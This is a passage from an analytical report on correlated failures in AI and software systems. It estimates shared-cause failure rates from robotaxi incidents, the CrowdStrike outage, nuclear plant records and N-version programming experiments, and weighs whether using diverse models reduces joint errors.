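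An estimate of aggregation risk covers the mechanism, the correlation and the financial loss, which have to be tested separately. One well-documented incident can confirm the mechanism, as the two Phoenix collisions did for Waymo's prediction software. Measuring the correlation requires data on many triggers, including those that every car handled safely. Testing the financial loss also requires insurance claims and policy terms.

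### How nuclear engineers use failure records

Nuclear engineers have long used incident records to estimate joint failures. For *CCF Parameter Estimates*, Idaho National Laboratory analysts search US plants' event reports and equipment-failure reports for common-cause failures. They use the most recent 15 years of data so that the estimates reflect current industry performance. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives estimates based on records through 2020.

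The simplest common-cause parameter is the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from causes shared with its duplicates. Suppose the records for pumps installed in pairs show 36 occasions when one pump failed alone and two when a shared cause disabled both. That makes 40 pump failures, four of them from shared causes, so the beta factor is 4/40, or 0.1.

Often the cause is uncertain. Suppose both pumps failed on one more occasion, but nobody found out whether the failures were connected. The beta factor is 6/42 (0.14) if they were and 4/42 (0.10) if they were not. Analysts can weight each possibility by how likely they think it is. If they consider the two equally likely, they add one shared failure instead of two or none, and the beta factor becomes 5/42 (0.12). They record the weights in an "impact vector", which has one entry for each possible number of components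 disabled together.

Researchers could give the Wuhan stoppage or the Cruise stalls partial weight, which would include them without treating a suspected cause as established. But choosing the weight is a judgement, and when there are only a few joint failures, one uncertain case can change the result a lot. It therefore makes sense to also publish the results with the uncertain cases left out and with them fully counted.

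The beta factor assumes that a shared cause disables every duplicate, which is reasonable for a pair of pumps but not for a fleet of cars. Alpha factors are more flexible because they give the fraction of failure events in which exactly one component fails, exactly two fail, and so on. In the original pump example, two of the 38 events disabled both pumps, so the alpha factor for two failures is about 0.05.

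Cars also differ from backup pumps in that a plant may need both pumps at once, while cars with the same software are usually in different places. Nearly every failure caused by a fault in Waymo's driving software has a cause that the whole fleet shares. If a shared cause were enough to count, the beta factor for these failures would be close to 1, even though many of them involve a single car. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) defines a software common-cause failure more narrowly: two or more components must fail concurrently, with both a shared cause and a "coupling mechanism" that links them. A study of driving would have to specify how close in time and place two failures must be to count as a joint failure.

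Common-cause failures are so rare that nuclear regulators and engineers from several countries pool their records. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes this exchange. Robotaxi companies could do the same, which would help because no single fleet has had many large failures.

### Seven cars, and how many others?

On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The recall report does not give the number of cars that encountered the same conditions and stayed out.

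If the seven cars that failed were the only ones exposed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the probability that an exposed car fails is about 59 to 100 percent. The lower limit is the probability at which seven cars out of seven would fail only 2.5 percent of the time (0.59 to the power of 7 is about 0.025). If 70 cars were exposed, the interval is about 4 to 20 percent. The seven incidents therefore can't show whether most exposed cars fail unless we know how many were exposed.

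These intervals assume that the count of seven is complete, that every exposed car had the same probability of failing and that the cars failed independently. The last assumption is doubtful, because the cars ran the same software and some may have followed others into the lane. If all seven came to the same closure, they may provide little more information than one car would. With only one closure on record, and failures there, the interval for the probability that a similar closure causes failures is 2.5 to 100 percent. Even this interval overstates what the data show, since the closure is on record only because cars failed there.

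The distribution of the failures matters as much as their number. Suppose the 70 exposed cars were spread over ten closures, with seven cars at each. If all seven failures happened at one closure, the correlation between cars at the same closure would be 1, because they either all failed or all passed. If the failures happened one at a time at seven different closures, the estimated correlation would be about −0.1. In both cases, ten percent of the cars failed, and an interval that treats the cars as independent is 4 to 20 percent. But in the first case only one closure in ten had any failures, and the interval for that proportion is 0.3 to 44.5 percent.

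### Two citywide stoppages

San Francisco and Wuhan provide two fleet stoppages, but there is no count of the occasions when a fleet could have stopped and did not. If stoppages happen independently and at a constant rate, two events are compatible with an expected number between 0.24 and 7.2 over the same exposure (a 95 percent Poisson interval), which is a thirtyfold range.

Turning this into a rate requires measuring the exposure, for example by adding up how long each large fleet has operated in each city. If the total were 20 city-years (an invented figure), the true rate could be as low as one stoppage every 83 city-years or as high as one every three, and an insurer would charge very different premiums for those two risks.

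The rate has probably not been constant either. Fleets have grown, and Waymo changed its rules for dark traffic signals after the San Francisco blackout. The two stoppages may also have had unrelated mechanisms, which would leave only one event for each. The count also depends on how an event is defined. Including the Fourth of July gridlock and the November flooding in San Francisco would raise it to four, with an interval of 1.1 to 10.2. Even ten events would leave almost a fourfold range, from 4.8 to 18.4.

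The recorded driving incidents are too few, and too poorly counted, to confirm or reject an estimate of how often fleets fail together. They can still rule out extreme claims, such as the claim that a fleet's cars always stop independently.

### CrowdStrike as a hindcast

A failure in ordinary software has been measured better. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for its Falcon software that crashed millions of Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after about 90 minutes, and 90 percent of systems were working again about 19 hours later, according to CyberCube. Staff had to repair the affected computers by hand.

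In a hindcast, a risk model estimates a past event using information available before it. The early estimates of insured losses from the CrowdStrike outage were only a partial hindcast, because they were made with knowledge of which software had failed and how the fix was going. They tested whether the industry could estimate the losses from a known failure, but not whether anyone had correctly estimated the chance of such a failure.

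CyberCube based its estimate on its own catastrophe model, while the broker Guy Carpenter accounted for the waiting periods in cyber policies in *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024). The insurance data company Parametrix covered only the Fortune 500 list of the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, according to Insurance Journal's *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says* (2024). The ratings agency Fitch expected far higher losses, according to Reuters' *Insurers to see limited hit from CrowdStrike disruption, Fitch says* (2024). The chief executive of the insurer Beazley also expected losses in the billions, according to Insurance Insider's *Microsoft/CrowdStrike industry loss likely in low single-digit billions*.

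The later figure comes from *Into the Cyberverse* (2025), by Howden Re, another reinsurance broker. It puts the insured loss at 4.0 percent of that year's cyber premiums. With premiums of about $15 billion, that is roughly $600 million.

| Early estimate from | Estimated insured loss | Does the range include $600 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Guy Carpenter | $300 million to $1 billion | Yes |
| CyberCube | $400 million to $1.5 billion | Yes |
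| Parametrix | $540 million to $1.08 billion | Yes, but it covers only Fortune 500 companies |
| Beazley | Low single-digit billions | No |
| Fitch | Mid-to-high single-digit billions | No |

The two estimates for the whole market that gave numerical ranges did well, but their ranges were wide, which made them easier to get right. One rule scores each forecast by the width of its range, plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it, with lower scores being better. Guy Carpenter would score $700 million and CyberCube $1.1 billion, so Guy Carpenter does better because its range is narrower. The size of the penalty depends on how confident the forecaster claimed to be, and the published ranges came without a stated probability.

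The later figure is a broker's estimate, not a total of settled claims, so it may share assumptions with the earlier ones. But other evidence suggests that Fitch and Beazley were too pessimistic. Intelligent Insurer's *Beazley rides CrowdStrike easy street on below-par notifications* (2024) reports that Beazley said in August it had received only a small fraction of the notifications that followed less prominent single-supplier failures. A year after the outage, industry sources called its financial impact negligible in Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike’s outage, one year on*.

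The total economic damage is much less certain. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* cites Parametrix's estimate that Fortune 500 companies alone had $5.4 billion in direct losses, of which insurance would cover 10 to 20 percent. But *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) uses a later estimate of $1.7 billion for the event. An estimate for the whole event should not be lower than an estimate for one group of victims. A model that predicted $5 billion in economic damage would look accurate against the first figure but about three times too high against the second.

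The number of affected systems was another major uncertainty. As with the seven Waymo cars, nobody had the count that the result depended on. The insurer Coalition estimated that US policyholders had lost up to $960 million before coverage limits. Artemis, a news site about reinsurance, reported that Coalition's estimate would fall to $270 million or less if it assumed that a smaller share of systems was affected.

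### What happened in hospitals

Insured losses are a poor guide to how much a failure disrupts hospitals. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals (34 percent). The researchers were already scanning hospitals' internet services every few hours to detect ransomware attacks, so they had a record of normal conditions before the outage.

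Of the 1,098 disrupted services examined, 239 (22 percent) directly concerned patients. These included systems for viewing patients' records and medical images, and systems for fetal monitoring. More than half of all the services were irrelevant to patient care or impossible to identify. One set of scans, which checked connections to hospitals' record systems, found 128 failures on the day of the outage, compared with an average of six a day in the two weeks before.

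Most hospital services recovered within six hours, though about 8 percent took more than 48 hours. Cyber policies usually pay for lost business only after a waiting period of 8 to 12 hours, so an insurer could pay nothing for an outage that left doctors without records for a whole morning. Many policies also limit cover for failures that are not attacks (Fortune, 2024).

The hospital study is much closer to a proper test than the driving records because it defined its population and had a baseline. But the 34 percent is a share of all the hospitals the researchers could monitor, whether or not they used CrowdStrike's software, so it is not the failure rate among exposed hospitals. If half of the hospitals had the software and all the disruptions were among them, that rate would be 68 percent. The sample was also mostly hospitals that used Epic's record software, and the researchers did not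 confirm the outages with clinicians or measure harm to patients.

### What carries over to AI

The CrowdStrike outage is a reasonable model for a bad update that stops a whole robotaxi fleet or crashes every copy of a medical scribe. In each case, one supplier can send an update to all its customers within minutes, and how long the outage lasts depends on how quickly people can repair or replace the software.

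The CrowdStrike outage is a worse model for software that keeps running and gives wrong answers. Wrong answers may go unnoticed for months, and an insurer may receive the claims over several years. The faulty Falcon update also crashed the computers that installed it, whereas a faulty perception model fails only on certain scenes. An insurer that applied CrowdStrike's failure rate and recovery time to Epic's sepsis model or Waymo's utility-pole fault would expect far too many failures at once and expect them to end far too soon.

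The lesson about insurance terms does apply to AI failures. An insurer needs to know how long a failure lasts and whether each policy covers accidental faults.

### A study that researchers could do

Medical imaging is the easiest place to test an estimate of correlation, because researchers can run several products on the same patients and check the results against confirmed diagnoses.

Suppose that, at one hospital, two products miss 20 and 30 percent of cancers, and their misses have a correlation of 0.4. Before looking at a second hospital's images, researchers would publish a prediction that 13.3 percent of its cancers will be missed by both products. If the misses were independent, the figure would be 6 percent. Among 300 cancers, the published prediction gives 40 joint misses, and independence gives 18. Chance would usually keep the count between 28 and 52 if the published prediction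 were right, and between 10 and 26 if the misses were independent, so a few hundred cancers could show which prediction was better.

The second hospital might have fainter tumours or different scanners. If the prediction failed, the researchers would have to find out whether the correlation had changed or the products were just less accurate there. They could record each product's miss rate separately and group the cancers by how hard they were for radiologists to detect. The test should also use the same product versions at both hospitals.

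Driving would require much more data. Suppose two cars pass each of 1,000 closures, and each car has a 2 percent chance of driving in. The expected number of closures where both cars fail is 0.4 if the failures are independent and about 2.4 if their correlation is 0.1. Observing one or two such closures would not establish whether the failures are correlated. Operators would need to contribute logs from many thousands of closures, including those where nothing went wrong.

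A driving study could begin with these rules:

- The researchers publish their estimate, their definition of a joint failure and their scoring rule before they receive the data.
- The operators supply every closure that two or more cars passed within, say, six hours, whether or not any car failed.
- The researchers fit their model to one year's closures and score it on the next year's, comparing it with a model that assumes independence.
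- They keep all the cars at one closure in the same year's data, so that no trigger appears in both.

Operators will miss some cases, so the researchers should work out how far these could change the result. Suppose they find joint failures at 12 of 400 closures, or 3 percent. If they missed another 12 joint failures, the true figure is about 6 percent. If they instead missed 400 closures that every car passed safely, it is 1.5 percent. A conclusion that holds at both 1.5 and 6 percent is more useful than a precise one that depends on complete records.

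### Can small incidents tell us about disasters?

Even a good study of this kind would mostly cover small failures, but an insurer worries about a day when thousands of cars or hundreds of hospitals fail. If such a day has never happened, it may seem impossible to test an estimate of it with any amount of data about seven cars.

Henderson and colleagues tried to overcome this problem for cyber losses. They used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 small events, each with at least two victims, as well as four catastrophes. They then fitted a power law, a curve in which each tenfold increase in size makes an event rarer by the same factor, here about 5.5. Seismologists use similar curves to estimate the frequency of earthquakes larger than any they have recorded in a region.

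The fitted curve predicts an event 100 times as large as the biggest in the data about once every 206 years. But when Henderson and colleagues repeated the calculation on resampled versions of their data, the results had a standard deviation of 621 years, three times the estimate. Another common curve, the lognormal, fits the data about equally well but makes extreme events rarer, so we can't tell from the small events which curve is right for the large ones.

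The researchers also compared their prediction with older events. The curve predicts an event ten times the size of the largest in the data about once every 28 years. If that largest event cost $1 billion, nine events from 1998 to 2026 were at least ten times as large, and the chance of nine or more would be about one in a million if the prediction were right. But if the researchers start in 2005 and use CrowdStrike's $1.7 billion as the reference, only one event was large enough, which fits the prediction well. They give sensible reasons for preferring the later period, since the early years had unusually high losses. Still, the rules for such a test should be fixed first, because the same prediction can fail badly or pass easily depending on choices made after the results are known.

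A short record without a disaster cannot show whether the estimates are right either. In CyberCube's model, a year with losses of 234 percent of premiums occurs once in 200 years. Even if the true rate were once in 50 years, an eight-year record would have an 85 percent chance of containing no such year. Howden Re's *Cygenesis* (2026) confirms that cyber catastrophe losses so far remain far below those of the major hurricane years in property insurance, so these models' estimates of extreme losses are untested.

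Small incidents can also mislead when a system behaves differently beyond some limit. Waymo's confirmation checks had worked in smaller power cuts, so a curve fitted to those would have predicted little trouble from the San Francisco blackout. But someone who knew how many staff and cars there were, and how long each answer took, could have predicted the queue of requests without having seen one before. Testing a system's parts can therefore reveal a danger that past losses do not.

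Nuclear engineers combine the two kinds of evidence. *Common-Cause Failure Treatment in Event Assessment* (Kelly, Shen and colleagues, 2010) describes how analysts put an observed equipment failure into a model of the plant to estimate how serious the situation was. Researchers could do the same with the seven cars in closed lanes by estimating how often road workers stand where the cars drove and how many more cars would have arrived before Waymo intervened. They could check both figures against ordinary data, even though nobody was hurt.

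Insurers use stress scenarios for what remains untestable. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (Lopez and Nkameni, 2026) develops a method for calibrating scenarios of a major cloud outage, because so few large accumulation events have happened. A scenario can show whether an insurer would survive if half of its clients lost a service for a day, even if the probability of that outage isn't known accurately. The insurer does need an accurate probability to set a fair price. The objection therefore holds for the probability of the largest AI failures, which small incidents can't confirm, but not for the failure rates, staff limits and recovery times that determine how bad those failures would be.

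## Would using different models have prevented these failures?

Operators and hospitals can try to make a large failure less likely without knowing its exact probability. One obvious precaution is diversity, or using several different models instead of one. Different cars or hospitals can run different models, so that a fault in one model affects fewer of them. Or each car or hospital can run several models and compare their answers to try to catch an error before it does harm.

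### Fewer units with the same fault

Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis with the same software, and a fault stops them all on one evening in 1,000. If two companies instead ran 500 cars each, with unrelated software that was just as prone to faults, all 1,000 cars would stop on only one evening in a million. But 500 of them would stop on about two evenings in 1,000. In both cases, an average of one car would stop per evening.

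Whether the city is better off depends on how many stopped cars it can cope with. If its fire engines can get past 500 stopped cars but not 1,000, the split is a great improvement. If 100 are enough to block the main roads, the split will double the number of evenings when those roads are blocked.

Using different models also gives people a second chance at a correct result. Suppose every hospital uses the same model, which detects 70 percent of cases of a certain cancer. If it misses a patient's cancer, the next hospital will probably miss it too. If two hospitals used different models that each detected only 60 percent of cases, and the models' errors were independent, a patient with the cancer who visited both would have an 84 percent chance of detection.

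### How a better algorithm can make both users worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if nothing unusual happens and the algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human reviewer, who works independently of the other firm's, or a shared algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

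In an invented example, there are one good candidate and two unsuitable ones. A human reviewer ranks the good candidate first 60 percent of the time, second 20 percent and last 20 percent. The algorithm ranks it first 70 percent of the time, second 15 percent and last 15 percent. Both put the unsuitable candidates in random order.

| Rankings used | Each firm's chance of hiring the good candidate | Chance that one of them does |
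|---|---|---|
| Two human reviewers | 44% | 88% |
| One reviewer and one algorithm | 40.5% with the reviewer, 50.5% with the algorithm | 91% |
| The same algorithm at both firms | 42.5% | 85% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. But when both use it, each is less likely to hire the good candidate than when both use reviewers. If the shared ranking puts that candidate last, neither firm hires them, whereas a second reviewer might have noticed the first one's mistake.

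Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm has this effect if two conditions hold. One is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top choice is still better on average than its second choice. The other is that the firm hiring second does better when the firm hiring first uses a less accurate ranking.

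The effect disappears if the algorithm is good enough. If it ranked the good candidate first 80 percent of the time and second 10 percent of the time, two firms sharing it would hire that person 90 percent of the time, more often than two reviewers would. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives an upper bound on the welfare loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there.

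The paradox also depends on competition. Hospitals don't compete for a sepsis patient the way firms compete for a job candidate, so Epic's customers would not necessarily have been better off with less accurate models of their own. An independent second look is still valuable in medicine, because a patient can seek another opinion.

### The case for one shared system

A shared system can be improved using everyone's experience. Suppose a software fault causes one collision every 10 million miles, and a country's robotaxis drive 10 million miles a month. If they all run the same software, the fault will cause a collision after about a month on average, and one repair can remove it from every car. If half the cars run a different system, a fault this rare in either system will take about two months to cause a collision, and repairing one system won't repair the other.

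A single system also lets engineers concentrate their testing. But sharing a model doesn't guarantee that every user gets a fix, since each hospital with Epic's original sepsis model decides when to replace it.

Using different models also costs more money. Writing N independent versions of a program costs roughly N times as much as writing one, though AI coding tools have made this much cheaper, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). For a car or a medical product, writing the software is only part of the cost, because each model needs its own tests and maintenance, and a car that runs two models at once needs more computing power.

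### The 1986 experiment

Comparing several systems can catch an error only if at least one of them avoids it. Software engineers faced this problem earlier with N-version programming. In this method, separate teams write programs from the same requirements, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority answer. If each of three programs fails on one in 1,000 inputs and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

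In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students worked from the same requirements and were told not to discuss the project with each other. The researchers ran every program on one million randomly generated cases and checked the answers against those of another program they had good reason to trust.

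Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99 percent of tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

Voting still helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives average failure rates of about 700 per million for a single program and 40 per million for a vote among three. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed only about once per million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated its failure rate by a factor of about 40.

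### Why separate designs fail on the same inputs

Some of the students' errors came from the same misunderstanding. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers when a computer rounds the numbers. In another case, two programs checked whether three points lay on a line but overlooked one possible arrangement. One failed 231 times and the other 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

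Programs can also fail together because of different mistakes. Knight and Leveson found joint failures caused by apparently unrelated faults, sometimes in different parts of the programs. They concluded that certain inputs require a difficult calculation that programmers can get wrong in more than one way.

A little algebra shows why this matters. Let *q* be the probability that a newly written program fails on a given input, which is higher for harder inputs. If two programmers work entirely independently, the probability that both programs fail on a randomly chosen input is the average of *q*², which equals

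(average of *q*)² + variance of *q*.

If failures were independent, the probability of a joint failure would equal the first term alone. The variance is zero if all inputs are equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and joint failures are more common than they would be under independence, even when the programmers have nothing in common. The same effect appears in the earlier example of medical images in which a disease barely shows.

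### The criticisms and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment. They said the problem was too small to allow much diversity, that Knight and Leveson had used a casual programming process and too few acceptance tests, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them.

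Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were at least as reliable as those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The 200 acceptance tests served only to screen programs for the experiment, and the students had already done their own testing. Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson found in their preliminary analysis affected programs from both universities, so copying is an unlikely explanation.

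They also pointed out that the UCLA team had counted identical faults rather than joint failures, and had not tested for independence. The team's 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left programmers less room to differ. A later NASA experiment tested 20 programs and also found that their failures were not independent.

The reply is convincing on the main point, since nobody had produced data that supported independence. But student programs of a few hundred lines can't show how often larger commercial systems would fail together. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for their problem, and they did not conclude that N-version programming was useless.

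Testing may not be able to show whether different models would fail independently in the most critical systems. US aviation rules in practice allow such systems no more than one failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent at this level of reliability.

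### The same experiment with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the interceptor experiment with programs written by AI. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 combinations produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if the programs had failed independently.

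Many of the programs had the same error. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Different models made this mistake in different programming languages.

Majority votes among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the single programs' failures came from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. Voting was good at overruling that program, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the voters make. The groups of three that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, probably mostly because of the circle error.

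### Mixing models in medicine and driving

Recent medical results are less encouraging. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave language models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions without images. They also combined models into four groups of three, and each group answered by majority vote under three conditions.

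On average, the votes were slightly less accurate than the best model in each group and produced more high-risk errors, wrong answers that could cause serious harm if a doctor acted on them. The votes did better than the average of the 34 models tested, so they might still be useful to a hospital that doesn't know which model is best.

Without added evidence, all three models in a group gave the same wrong answer to 5.9 percent of questions. The average error rate of the 34 models was 26.5 percent. If three models with that error rate made errors independently, all three would be wrong on only 1.9 percent of questions, even counting cases where their wrong answers differed. All 34 models were wrong on at least two of the same questions, which suggests that hard questions explain much of the overlap.

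Choosing models from different developers did not reliably reduce shared errors. Three Qwen models of different sizes shared a wrong answer on 7.5 percent of questions, compared with 4.5 percent for one group of models from three developers and 7.0 percent for another. The second mixed group's models were large and capable, so its higher rate fits Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models share more errors. But there were only 200 questions, so these differences amount to six questions at most.

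Better evidence helped far more than voting. When clinicians supplied a short explanation that supported the correct answer, the models' average accuracy rose from 73.5 to 94.1 percent. The higher figure is an upper limit, because the clinicians knew the answers when they wrote the explanations.

A legal test produced a similar result. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports 84.3 percent accuracy for a majority vote among 15 models and 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but majority voting provided no way to identify which one.

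Voting can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. *HalluCXR* (2026) combined the findings of six models on chest X-rays. When a finding was accepted if any one model reported it, the rate of invented findings was 0.329 and the rate of missed findings was 0.124. Requiring three models to agree cut the rate of invented findings to 0.054 but raised the rate of missed findings to 0.530, which would be a bad tradeoff in cancer screening.

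Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested combinations of two and three object detectors on images from a driving simulator. Some combinations used different models, and others used images from different cameras on the same car. Nagao and Machida measured the share of objects that at least one detector got right and the share that all of them got right.

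Suppose two detectors examine a scene containing a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, only one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. No voting rule can recover the dog, so the best possible rule would recover two of the three objects and the worst would recover one. These measures can help engineers choose detectors that make different mistakes, but results from a simulator can't show how often two production cars would miss the same pedestrian.

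A car that compares two driving models also needs a rule for when they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red if its two programs gave different results. A stopped train is usually safe, but a robotaxi that stops or asks for help in a traffic lane can cause the kind of jam seen in San Francisco.

### Four cases with a different system

In Phoenix, the shared component at fault was Waymo's prediction software, so adding a second driving model would have targeted the source of the failure. If half the fleet had run a model that predicted the towed pickup's motion correctly, each of the two cars would have had an even chance of avoiding it, and the chance of both collisions would have fallen to one in four. But two separate models might both fail on an input as unusual as a pickup towed backwards at an angle.

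Leaving some cars on an older release for longer is a cheaper form of diversity. An update in August 2025 introduced the fault behind the school-bus recall. If Waymo had kept half its cars on the previous software for a few months, fewer cars would have had the fault, and comparing the two halves might have revealed it sooner.

In San Francisco, a second driving model would have helped little if it had followed the same rule about asking for confirmation at dark signals. A second remote-assistance service would have helped only if it had added staff. In the earlier invented example, 600 cars sent 30 requests a minute to staff who could answer 20. Splitting the cars and staff equally between two services would leave each with 15 requests a minute and the capacity to answer 10, so requests would queue at both.

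A second service that could answer another 20 requests a minute would provide enough capacity for all 30. Staff who normally help cars in another city could provide that extra capacity during a local blackout. Waymo instead changed the stopping rule, which reduces the number of requests. Both remedies address a component that contributed to the failure. A backup service would be more useful if the first had gone offline, and a second network connection might have helped in Wuhan if a lost connection caused that failure.

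The hospitals that used Epic's first sepsis model shared its weights, inputs and definition of sepsis. Refitting the model to each hospital's own patients would have changed only the weights. The definition dated sepsis from the time a clinician intervened, so a model refitted at Michigan would have learned to predict when Michigan's clinicians would act. It might have ranked patients better without giving an earlier warning.

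In 2022, Epic changed the definition and reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders. These changes addressed the likely causes more directly, but Epic introduced local fitting at the same time. To separate the effects, researchers could compare locally fitted copies of the new model with a single copy trained on all the hospitals' data.

Local fitting also loses some of the benefit of pooling data across hospitals. A hospital with 10,000 past stays and a sepsis rate of 4 percent would have only 400 sepsis cases for fitting its model. Local fitting probably would not have prevented the surge in alerts in 2020, because no hospital had COVID-19 patients in its earlier records.

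Adding a second model to the algorithm that predicted patients' costs would not have helped if the second model also predicted costs. Ron and colleagues' experiment has a related limit, because it counted a program as correct if it matched a fixed specification. If the specification is wrong, a vote among programs that follow it will produce the same error.

Changing the prediction target addresses this shared component. One shared model that predicted patients' health well would have been fairer than ten separate models that predicted their bills.
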